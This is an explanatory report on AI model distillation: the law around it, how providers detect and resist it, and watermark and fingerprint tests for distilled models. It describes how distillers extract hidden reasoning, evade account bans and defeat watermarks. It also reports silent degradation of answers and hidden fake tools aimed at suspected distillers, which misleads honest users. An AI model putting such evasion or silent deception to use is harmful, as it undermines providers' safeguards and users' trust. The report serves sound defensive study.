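The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows criminal prosecutions and civil suits. It might at first seem to cover a customer who uses a model for a purpose the provider has forbidden.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court largely ruled out applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to people who misuse access they are entitled to. Van Buren, a police officer, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the statute concerns which parts of a system a person may enter, not why they enter. By the same reasoning, a customer who uses a valid account to train a competing model has broken a contract but probably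 has not violated the CFAA.

The legal position may change once the provider has shut the customer out. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court in New York upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get at protected records. Sokhansanj sees this as a possible model for cases against distillers who use false accounts or get around a ban. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) bar anyone the company has previously removed, which makes it harder for a returning user to claim in such a case that they had permission.

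The comparison with *Cuomo* is imperfect because those defendants impersonated real people to obtain records the public could not see, while a reseller that returns under an invented name gets a product the provider sells to the public. A court might still find that the ban had ended the reseller's authorisation, but it would have to decide whether giving a false name on a sign-up form is enough like using a stolen password.

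The distiller may be harder to prosecute than the reseller. If it only received a file of replies, it never accessed the provider's computers, so a prosecutor would have to show that it directed or conspired with the reseller.

Commentators disagree about how useful the CFAA is. Sokhansanj considers it the most promising legal route, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that it may fit better than trade secret law. Henderson and Lemley thought it unlikely to help developers much, but they wrote before Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed reports of false identities in 2026. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, doubts that the CFAA or trade secret law can cope with industrial-scale extraction. Just Security also concedes that American indictments under any law would be difficult to enforce against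 people in China.

A regulator could also treat distillation as unfair competition. Melissa Holyoak, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in breach of OpenAI's policies. The regulator would not need to show a contract between the two companies, but would still rely on OpenAI's private rules to decide what was unfair.

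### The competition objection

Critics object that these bans let established companies choose who may compete with them. For example, a start-up that builds its product with GPT may not use the outputs it has paid for to develop a competing model. Henderson and Lemley call the restrictions on competition "noxious as a matter of public policy" and think that antitrust law, among other doctrines, might make them unenforceable. They also worry that the terms deter good-faith researchers, who may not want to risk losing their accounts to find out what a court would allow.

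The charge of hypocrisy could embarrass a developer in court if it sued a distiller. The distiller's lawyers could cite the developer's own argument that training on public data is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes a passage in which Lemley and Henderson also make the charge of hypocrisy.

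Sokhansanj accepts that distillers may be free-riding but gives more weight to the danger of market concentration. Developers have relied on open-source software, published research and data from their users. He argues that if they can learn from everyone and stop others from learning from their models, the few companies with the most computing power and user data will become more dominant.

Just Security argues for protection on economic grounds. Developers spend billions of dollars on training and try to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees, so they have less reason to invest if a rival can cheaply copy the resulting abilities and give them away. This argument is strongest for the largest distillation campaigns. It is a much weaker justification for SpaceXSI's ban, which also covers a customer whose model would never compete with Grok.

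An antitrust challenge would also be difficult, because American courts usually want evidence that a company has power over a market, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI compete hard with one another. A start-up can also distil DeepSeek's R1, whose model licence permits it. But a start-up that wants to learn from the best closed American models cannot get permission by switching between the four companies, because each has a similar ban. Each company may have adopted its ban independently, which would normally be lawful. An agreement between them to keep the bans would be much easier to challenge.

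Henderson and Lemley see a drawback to their own argument. If courts refuse to enforce the bans on competition, they may also refuse to enforce some terms against harmful uses, and developers would lose one of their few tools against misuse. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid. A bill now before Congress would partly do this by punishing foreign distillers, but Maldonado objects that it relies too heavily on breaches of the companies' own terms.

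### Lawsuits and closed accounts

In 2025 Henderson and Lemley reported that no developers had sought damages or a court order to enforce any of their terms of service, including bans on distillation, although some had suspended accounts. They noted, for example, that image-model developers had not sued people who used their models to make sexual images of others without consent. San Francisco's city attorney had sued website operators over such images.

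Neither Sokhansanj (2026) nor Just Security (2026) describes a lawsuit by an AI developer against a distiller. Just Security says companies that successfully extract a model's abilities face "no meaningful legal or commercial consequences".

Distance only partly explains developers' restraint. Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models gave OpenAI a possible defendant that is in the United States and has plenty of money. Sokhansanj discusses the testimony but mentions no claim by OpenAI over it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that legal fees explain the restraint, since the developers are some of the largest companies in the world. They suspect that developers know their case is uncertain.

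A developer may also have more to lose than to gain from a test case. A clause that no court has examined can deter a cautious company, whereas a ruling against one provider would weaken other providers' similar clauses. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose changing these incentives across AI contracts by having the law void problematic terms and penalise companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable terms.

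Closing an account is much easier than suing. Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its restrictions, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. SpaceXSI can slow down or block particular requests and replies without notice. Neither company has to prove a violation in court first, and the customer may not learn what evidence the company relied on.

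Banning an account stops only future requests from that account. Just Security reports that when Anthropic closed the accounts behind the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, other accounts replaced them within hours. The distiller also keeps the replies it has already collected.

Ending the contract might help the distiller. OpenAI's business agreement lists the provisions that continue after termination, and the ban on training competing models is not among them. OpenAI could still sue over breaches before termination, but a former customer could argue that it was free to train on its saved outputs afterwards. This argument is weaker under Anthropic's terms, which also preserve any provision that must outlast the contract to serve its purpose.

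## Can a provider detect or prevent distillation of its model?

A provider can often detect a large distillation campaign, but seldom from a single request. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that distillers could extract far less of their models' hidden reasoning than before. Ordinary answers are much harder to protect, because anything that makes them useless to a distiller tends to make them worse for honest customers.

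### What a provider can see

CNAS sorts the available evidence into four kinds. Prompts show what a customer is asking for. Identity covers the account's name, payment method, age and access key. Network data show where requests come from and whether that fits the customer's stated location. Behaviour includes the number and timing of requests, templates that recur across accounts, and how quickly a customer switches to a new model.

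A single prompt is weak evidence of distillation. A university might ask a model to mark an essay and explain each mark, and a distiller who wants to train a grader might send the same request. The provider can better tell them apart by looking at many requests together. Suppose 200 accounts each send 50 programming problems a day. Each account could belong to a busy programmer, but if they share a few payment cards and send variations on one template at the same times, they probably belong to a single customer making 10,000 requests a day. Anthropic found shared payment methods and synchronised timing in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek. It now runs software that looks for coordinated accounts as well as software that checks individual requests.

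Repeated suspicious prompts are stronger evidence of distillation than a single one. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller, and a distiller is twice as likely as anyone else to send a certain kind of prompt. One such prompt raises the odds to only about 1 in 5,000. Twenty would raise them to about 100 to 1 in favour of distillation if each were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because a company that sells data analysis may send the same template all day. Signs that accounts are secretly connected are therefore stronger evidence than volume. A distiller who needs only 1,000 examples, the number used in s1, may not produce enough traffic to stand out.

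### Resellers and cloud platforms

A developer sees all four kinds of evidence only when customers use its own API. Many customers reach models through other companies, and CNAS describes how the developer sees less evidence under each of these arrangements.

| Who handles the request | What the handler can see | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon's | All four kinds of evidence | Little or nothing |
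| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | The customer's account and requests | Prompts that appear to come from the routing service, if the developer hosts the model |
| Routing software that the customer runs | Everything, but the handler is the customer | Prompts, with whatever identity the customer presents |
| Unauthorised reseller | Varies, sometimes prompts and identities | Prompts under false identities, mixed with other customers' requests |

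Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the replies with the models' developers. Anthropic has a contract with companies that use Claude through Amazon, but this promise may leave it unable to check whether they comply. Amazon has the evidence but less reason than Anthropic to search it, since it also sells access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and doesn't depend on any one developer staying ahead.

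Routing services send each request to whichever host offers the best price or performance. A customer's 30,000 daily requests might be split evenly among three hosts, and each host would know about only the 10,000 it received. OpenRouter has a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but the customer decides whether to use it.

Unauthorised resellers make money by hiding their customers from providers, and one large reseller lists "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. But they can't hide the prompts, because the model has to process a prompt to answer it. This may be why providers have put so much work into classifiers, programs that check requests and replies for signs of extraction.

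### What companies gain by sharing evidence

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have begun to share information about distillation. A developer that sees only part of a campaign can learn from the others that the same addresses or templates have appeared elsewhere, which may give it enough evidence to act on a suspicion.

CNAS wants the Forum to go further and run a shared database of hashes, modelled on one that technology companies use against terrorist content. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and companies can compare hashes without showing each other their customers' prompts. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so ordinary hashes would match only identical prompts. Matching variations on a template would require codes that stay similar when the texts are similar, but such codes reveal more about what customers wrote.

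When CNAS published its paper in June 2026, xAI had not joined the Forum, and CNAS wanted the Forum to admit commercial routing services as well. American companies worry that this kind of cooperation between competitors might count as collusion under antitrust law. The Stored Communications Act also limits when they can disclose customers' messages and records, although it has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property. CNAS asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network addresses and hashed prompts, as the two agencies did for information about cyber threats in 2014.

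Clearer rules would speed up detection but would also make mistakes more harmful. If one developer wrongly suspects a start-up, the start-up can now buy access from another. If developers shared a list of suspects and acted on it, the start-up could lose access to every leading closed model at once.

### Identity checks and bans

Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. People in these groups can also find it hard to prove who they are. Toner (2026) told senators that American developers' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success", and that developers had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

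*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, says Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. These counts are a poor measure of success because they also rise when resellers open more accounts. How quickly a provider closes the accounts probably matters more. If an account that used to last a month lasts two hours, a reseller needs 360 times as many accounts to send requests at the same rate.

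### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 is protected from distillation when customers see only a summary of its reasoning. 许 reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore lowered the student's score by only 8.6 points. 许 doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so it's unclear how much of the 71.8% came from Claude.

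A hidden reasoning trace can also leak. The people behind the campaign that OpenAI reported in September 2026 got OpenAI's models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking any encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if a customer edits an earlier message. OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside software for reasoning. Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation history on some recent models. It also uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, sets stricter limits for accounts that keep trying, and has charged for blocked requests since 24 September.

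Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as measuring "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which had become 10 to 100 times lower. This figure does not count distillers who collect only Claude's finished answers, code or grades, or extraction that Anthropic fails to notice.

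The range from 90% to 99% is also wide. If distillers had been taking 10 billion reasoning tokens a month, a 90% cut would leave 1 billion and a 99% cut would leave 100 million. At 1 billion a month, about half a year would still be enough to collect a dataset the size of the one DeepSeek used to distil R1.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞 describes these figures as averages over OpenAI's internal tests, and O’Shei says they cover reasoning from earlier prompts in a conversation. For reasoning about the current request, DoNews reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models.

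If every real attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, the 16,000 suspicious prompts that OpenAI recorded over two days in July would have produced about 32 traces, compared with 8,640 at the old rate. Collecting 1,000 traces would take half a million attempts, and OpenAI would probably notice long before then. But 0.2% is an average, and it could mean that one method in 500 works every time. A distiller who found that method would keep using it. The tests also can't include methods that nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

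Measures against distillation also cause problems for honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when an AI agent works on its own, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that something has gone wrong. Outside auditors need to see the reasoning too. A provider could show full traces to auditors it trusts, but the auditors would then depend on the company they were checking. Some developers have also had to update their software to work with Anthropic's changes, and customers whose requests the classifier blocks by mistake still pay for them.

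Providers also lose money by refusing distillers' business. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue this way, amounting to trillions of tokens. At the early-2026 list price for Sonnet, a trillion output tokens would bring in $15 million, though input tokens cost less. CNAS thinks developers still have a strong incentive to stop distillation, because they lose more by helping a competitor than they gain from the sales. Anthropic is less optimistic about the industry, saying incentives often favour doing nothing. CNAS's argument is strongest for a company with its own leading model, and it doesn't apply to a business that only resells or hosts other companies' models.

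### Changing the answers

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that developers alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. In the DistillGuard experiments, Jiang tested several ways of altering answers, applying each to all of the teacher's replies before training the student on them. The table shows the strongest version of each method. The third column shows the score of the teacher's altered replies, which indicates the quality an honest customer would get.

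| Change to the teacher's replies | Student, math | Teacher, math | Student, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% | 91.5% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 72% | 90.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 60% | 93.9% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68% | 93.3% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 12.6% | 93.9% |

Rewording answers failed, probably because a student model can learn the same method from a correct solution in different words. Wrong answers hurt customers far more than they hurt the student's math or coding, though they lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Jiang concludes that no method combined strong protection with little harm to users.

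Two weaknesses in the experiment make this conclusion less certain. The student had probably scored at least as well at mathematics before Jiang trained it, so there was probably no benefit for the defence to remove. A teacher that could improve the student much more might be easier to protect. The teacher's fall to 12.6% is also strange, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't make a right answer wrong. The deletion may have removed or garbled many final answers, in which case the student's low score partly reflects damaged training data.

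Jiang altered everyone's replies, whereas the agencies want developers to target suspected distillers. Targeting spares most honest customers, but its success depends on how accurately the developer identifies distillers. Anthropic reports that its classifier for extraction attempts raises false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests examines a million requests, of which 1,000 come from distillers, and catches 900 of those. It will also flag 999 honest requests, so more than half of the requests it flags will be honest.

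A provider that deliberately gives wrong answers to suspected distillers may harm innocent customers, who could use those answers in a medical calculation or a piece of software without knowing they are wrong. If the provider openly blocks a request instead, an innocent customer can complain or go elsewhere. Distillers can often find and discard wrong answers by running the code or checking the arithmetic, so false answers do the most damage where nobody can easily check them.

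In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its measures against distillation were visible to users, but also that Fable 5 would silently give less effective help to people using it to develop competing models (quoted in Willison 2026). It expected the reduced help to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had already used hidden measures, according to Libon and colleagues, who describe a leak of Claude Code's source code. The leaked code showed that Anthropic's API could add fake software tools to the model's instructions without telling the user, presumably to contaminate the data of anyone who recorded the sessions.

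Silent changes would also complicate regulatory licensing. An authority that tests a model through an ordinary account might assess a deliberately weakened version, because it sends many similar, difficult prompts, as a distiller does.

### Antidistillation sampling

A subtler approach is to change the teacher's choice of words so that its answers remain useful to a reader but teach a student less. Antidistillation sampling, which researchers introduced in 2025, does this each time the teacher picks a token. The provider needs a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. With an ordinary temperature of 1, the teacher's probability *p(x)* for token *x* becomes

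$$p'(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}, \qquad \Delta(x) \approx \frac{\log s_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x)-\log s_{\theta}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Here *s<sub>θ</sub>(x)* is the proxy's probability for the token when its weights are *θ*. The direction *g* is the change in weights that makes the proxy worse at a chosen task fastest, and *ε* is the size of a tiny step in that direction. If the step makes a token more probable, training a student on that token should also make the student worse at the task, so the method favours that token. The number *λ* sets how strongly the method favours such tokens.

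For example, suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.55 and "then" 0.45, and *λΔ* is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "then". The new probabilities are about 0.43 for "so" and 0.57 for "then". Either word may suit the reader, but over thousands of tokens these choices make the answers worse as training examples. A small *λ* won't bring a word that makes no sense into the answer, because the word's starting probability is too low.

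In the original evaluation, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's own accuracy fell by 20%. That evaluation assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the raw responses. Libon and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 5,231 grade-school math problems, and found that cleaning up the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the three weakest settings they examined, a distiller who could make twice as many requests as there were questions recovered almost all of it. An optional feature that some APIs offer, and that Anthropic has removed from recent Claude models, nearly restored the student's accuracy at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

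The damage to honest users also helps the distiller, because the provider can't limit distillers to fewer requests than its honest customers need. If the altered teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs about 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer. When Libon and colleagues gave the distiller the same allowance as such a customer, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

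The tests used small models and problems with easily checked answers, so a distiller could tell which answers to request again. That would be harder with legal advice or long programs. Still, the tests show that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many questions the distiller has, how many requests it can make, and which API features it can use. Libon and colleagues warn that companies and regulators might otherwise rely on protection that a slightly more determined distiller can defeat.

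### Teachers outside the provider's control

None of these defences works on an open-weight teacher, because people can run the model without a provider checking accounts, filtering replies or altering the choice of words.

If one closed model is strongly protected, distillers may also switch to another. Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing its methods and urges other developers and hosts to adopt similar ones. But if a distiller has already used a closed model to train an open-weight student, anyone can distil from that student without sending any requests to the original provider.

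## Can a finished model be shown to be distilled?

An inspector who has only a finished model can sometimes show that it learned from a particular teacher's text. In laboratory experiments, the best tests caught most or all distilled students with few false alarms. They work best when the teacher's provider marked its text in advance, the developer trained on that text unchanged, and the inspector knows which subject to ask about. Further training or a moderate rewording of the text can defeat them. Researchers have tested them almost entirely on students trained on a teacher's text, not on students that learned only from the teacher's scores.

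### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In the simplest kind, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each step, and the software makes green tokens more likely. Suppose a teacher would end "The cat slept on the ..." with "sofa" 60% of the time, "bed" 30% and "roof" 10%, and the key makes "bed" and "roof" green. If the watermark doubles the weight of green tokens, the probabilities become about 43%, 43% and 14%. A student trained on thousands of watermarked texts picks up a fainter version of the same preferences, even though its developer doesn't know the key.

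To test a suspect, the inspector gives it *n* different openings and counts how often its next token is green. A model that never saw marked text should choose green tokens about half the time. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a cautious upper limit on the probability that such a model would reach a share *g* by luck:

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Here *γ* is the green fraction of the vocabulary, 0.5 in this case. If the suspect chooses green tokens 52% of the time over 10,000 openings, *p* is *e*<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.0003. At the same rate over 1,000 openings, *p* is 0.45, which is no evidence of a mark. A faint mark is therefore detectable if the inspector can ask enough questions.

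This kind of watermark makes the teacher worse, because it sometimes pushes it away from the best word. Xu and colleagues reduce the damage by using a small proxy model to predict which green words a student is likely to learn. They adjust the teacher's score for token *t* in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(G_t - L)$$

where *q<sub>t</sub>* is the proxy's probability for the token, *G<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and *L* is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens. If the proxy has the teacher's original probabilities in the cat example, *L* is 0.4, and the adjustments are +0.18 for "bed", +0.06 for "roof" and −0.24 for "sofa". The simple watermark gives "bed" and "roof" the same bonus, but this one puts most of its effort into "bed", which a student will actually write.

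The researchers tried both methods with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. In the most realistic setup, the inspector saw only the student's text, and the student came from a different family than the proxy. The new method caught 55% of distilled students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, while the simple watermark caught 24%. Zero false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The teacher scored 67% on grade-school math at this setting, compared with about 80% at a milder one, and few providers would accept that loss of accuracy for all their customers. They could mark only the responses to suspicious requests, but then the distiller's data would mix marked and unmarked text, and the signal weakens as the marked share falls.

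### Watermarks in commercial models

Newer watermarks avoid this cost because they don't favour any word on average. Software normally uses a random number to choose among plausible tokens. With one of these watermarks, the numbers come from the secret key and the preceding tokens, so they look random to anyone without the key. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a version built at Meta. In its basic form, the detector recovers the number *R<sub>t</sub>*, between 0 and 1, that the key assigned to each token in the text, and calculates

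$$S = -\sum_t \ln(1-R_t)$$

In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to the score on average, so a 400-token passage should score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. Marked text scores higher because it contains more tokens with high numbers. A score of 480 would be four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Sander and colleagues report that student models inherit this kind of mark too.

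Such watermarks are already in wide use. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also appears in text that customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This gives the watermark an advantage over account monitoring, because a reseller can hide a customer's identity but still passes on the marked text.

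The watermark has limits as evidence of distillation. It is weak in computer code, one of the main things distillers want, because Anthropic notes that the model often can't choose another word there. It also doesn't identify the customer. And it can't help with the Claude campaigns that Anthropic reported in February and June 2026, because the text collected in them predates the watermark.

### Detecting a watermark from the student's text alone

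Counting marked tokens in a student's text works poorly for the newer watermarks, because the student has to repeat short sequences from the teacher's text before the inspector has anything to count. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test that still needs only the suspect's text:

1. The teacher answers a set of math questions under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used with customers.
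2. The inspector asks the suspect 1,900 other math questions and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer.
3. For each collection of answers, the inspector calculates how the weights of a small "probe" model would have to change to make those answers more likely. Each collection thus becomes a direction in the space of possible weight changes.
4. The inspector removes the directions that unmarked models have in common, which reflect the subject matter.
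5. The inspector ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect never learned from marked text, the real key is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With *M* decoys, of which *k* match at least as well as the real key, the probability of such a good rank by chance is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1}$$

If the real key comes first among 1,000, *p* is 0.001.

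The researchers distilled a 14-billion-parameter teacher into 1,200 students of 24 types, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The earlier token-counting test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Anthropic says its watermark depends on "a few words that come before", so the three-token figures may be closer to commercial practice.

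Chang and colleagues found that the test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the task, and concluded that a distiller can escape detection only by giving up the capability. Their main experiment broadly supports this, with one exception. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 87% of grade-school math problems after distillation, but the test caught only 24% of its copies when the key used three tokens.

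Changes to the student or its training data made a much bigger difference. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a figure of about 1% is no better than chance. Each group contained 10 to 100 students.

| Condition | Key uses one preceding token | Key uses three |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the student | 100% | 95% |
| Developer compresses the weights to 8 bits | 100% | 99% |
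| Developer adds reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| Developer fine-tunes on unmarked math in eight languages | 16% | 4% |
| Developer fine-tunes on unmarked science and code reasoning | 1% | 1% |
| Developer lightly rewords the teacher's text before training | 100% | 70% |
| Developer rewords it moderately | 0% | 0% |
| Inspector asks about code instead of math | 5% | 4% |

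None of the measures that defeated the test made the students worse at grade-school math, and students trained on reworded text scored higher than those trained on the original. A commercial developer normally fine-tunes on data from many sources, so it might erase the visible signal without trying to. Mixing sources during distillation has a similar effect. With a three-token key, the test did no better than chance when up to 10% of the training examples were marked, but it detected more than 90% of students when at least 75% were marked.

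An inspector who has the student's weights and the exact texts used to train it can do better. An older test using both still caught 82% to 97% of students, at a 1% false-alarm rate, after the fine-tuning on science and code that hid the mark from the text-only test. A provider may have those texts in its logs, but if the developer reworded them before training, the provider has only the originals, and the older test did much worse with those.

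Other marks may survive more dilution. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a fingerprint tied to grade-school math that passed to a student model when only 50 of the student's 1,000 training examples were questions on that subject. The student showed the fingerprint in 57 of 100 math answers, well above the 22 needed for a detection, but in none of 100 answers on other subjects. As with Chang and colleagues' test, an inspector who asks about the wrong subject will miss the fingerprint.

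Tests also need control models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that detectors found in 79% to 81% of the texts written by an 8-billion-parameter student. The detectors also flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked teacher, although the researchers had set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The difference is small, but an inspector who relied on the 1% rate would overstate the evidence. *RedAct* (2026) recommends also testing an unmarked student and trying the wrong key. It treats a hit as evidence of reuse, "not as cryptographic proof of ownership".

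### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Without a watermark, the inspector has to look for patterns that occur naturally in the teacher's text. The inspector can measure how well the suspect model predicts text from several possible teachers and choose the best match, but this often picks the wrong teacher because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier version of the suspect. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

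$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where *ℓ<sub>S</sub>* is the suspect's average prediction error on the candidate's text and *ℓ<sub>R</sub>* is the earlier version's. Suppose the suspect's error is 0.8 on text from teacher A and 0.5 on text from teacher B, while its earlier version scored 1.2 and 0.6. The suspect predicts B's text better, but it has improved by 0.4 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's. A is therefore the more likely teacher.

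The inspector needs both models' token probabilities, which usually means having their weights. In a controlled experiment, the method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 students. The students had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and their teachers had 8 to 120 billion. The method also identified DeepSeek's R1 out of ten candidates for seven publicly released students of R1. When the teacher had followed highly customised instructions that the inspector didn't know, accuracy fell to 50%.

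Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. Rawat and colleagues detected all 12 students of two reasoning models but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. They then removed the true teacher from the list to check whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. This happened with none of the 19 students when the researchers had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but with five when they had set it without that teacher's students. For R1's students, the test detected six of seven and produced no false positives.

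The method's biggest weakness is that it relies on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, it never identified R1 as the teacher. Providers of closed models hide their traces, so an outside inspector would have little to compare with a suspected model. OpenAI or Anthropic could supply the hidden traces of its own models, but the accuser would then be providing much of the evidence.

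The results for well-known models show how confusing this evidence can be. For R1, the test ranked OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ near the top, which fits OpenAI's suspicions. But the test used a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the earlier version of R1, and the two models differ in many ways besides any distillation. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, the test ranked R1 and the early QwQ highest. This could be misread as evidence that OpenAI had distilled DeepSeek's model. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, think that all three models may instead carry traces of o1. They describe these results as preliminary.

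### Training shadow models

In *Poster*, a short conference paper, Chen and Du (2026) built their own examples of models that were and weren't distilled from a particular teacher. They trained 50 copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, and another 50 on reference answers that didn't come from the teacher. They then measured how well each of these "shadow models" predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions, and checked which group the suspect model resembled more closely.

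Individual questions barely separated distilled models from independently trained ones, but adding up the evidence from all 500 separated them completely. The test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level and flagged no independently trained model. A version that used only each model's most likely next token, without probabilities, did equally well. Models trained on reworded reasoning gave results closer to those of independently trained models but were still detectable at a 5% level.

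The 2% level comes from the number of shadow models. The significance calculation uses the same ranking formula as the watermark test, so with 50 innocent shadow models the smallest possible *p* is 1/51. Reaching 0.1% would take 999. Training that many is practical for a 3-billion-parameter model but not for a frontier-sized one.

The test also assumes that the inspector knows some of the questions used to train the suspect, perhaps from the provider's logs, and can copy the suspect's training procedure. The innocent shadow models had learned only from reference answers, so a suspect that legally learned to reason from another model might resemble the guilty group more closely than the innocent one. Chen and Du don't report testing such a suspect, although it would be among the models most likely to be accused in a real dispute.

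### Finding which questions were in the training data

Another approach tests whether the suspect model trained on particular questions. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a distilled student gives its tokens unusually high probabilities when it answers a question from its training set. For each of the first 300 tokens of an answer, the method measures how far the token's probability falls below a high reference level, then averages the shortfalls. A low average suggests that the student trained on the question. With a 32-billion-parameter student, the method identified 47% of the training questions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It requires the student's token probabilities but not the teacher's answers.

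The test gives weak evidence about any one question but could give strong evidence across many. Of 1,000 questions that a provider had logged from suspicious accounts, it should flag about 470 if the suspect model was trained on all of them and about ten if it was trained on none. The questions would have to be unusual, because many developers train on the same public problem sets. The result wouldn't identify the teacher, since the developer could have sent the same questions to several models.

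### Weak signs

Some signs of distillation can be noticed without a special test. For example, a model may introduce itself as Claude. But it could have picked up the name from chat transcripts on the web. A careful distiller can also delete every mention of the name from the data, so this sign is most likely to expose a careless developer.

Similar phrasing, such as the overlap between DeepSeek's updated R1 and Gemini, is slightly better evidence because it is harder to remove completely. Rawat and colleagues found a more specific pattern: OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual typographical characters more often than other models do. Four models distilled from o1 clearly showed the same pattern. But three Gemma models used as controls, and presumed not to be distilled from o1, also showed a smaller but statistically significant effect. The researchers therefore treat the pattern as a cue that needs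 other evidence to support it.

### Scores, mixed teachers and students of students

A student that learned only from a teacher's scores would be very hard to catch. A reply such as "7 out of 10" has almost no room for a watermark, and the student never trains on the teacher's prose. Rawat and colleagues' test might still detect it if the scores had pushed the student towards the kind of text the teacher writes. An inspector who guessed that the suspect had learned this way could also train shadow models on the teacher's scores. Both approaches are plausible, but the papers that introduced these tests include no experiments on either.

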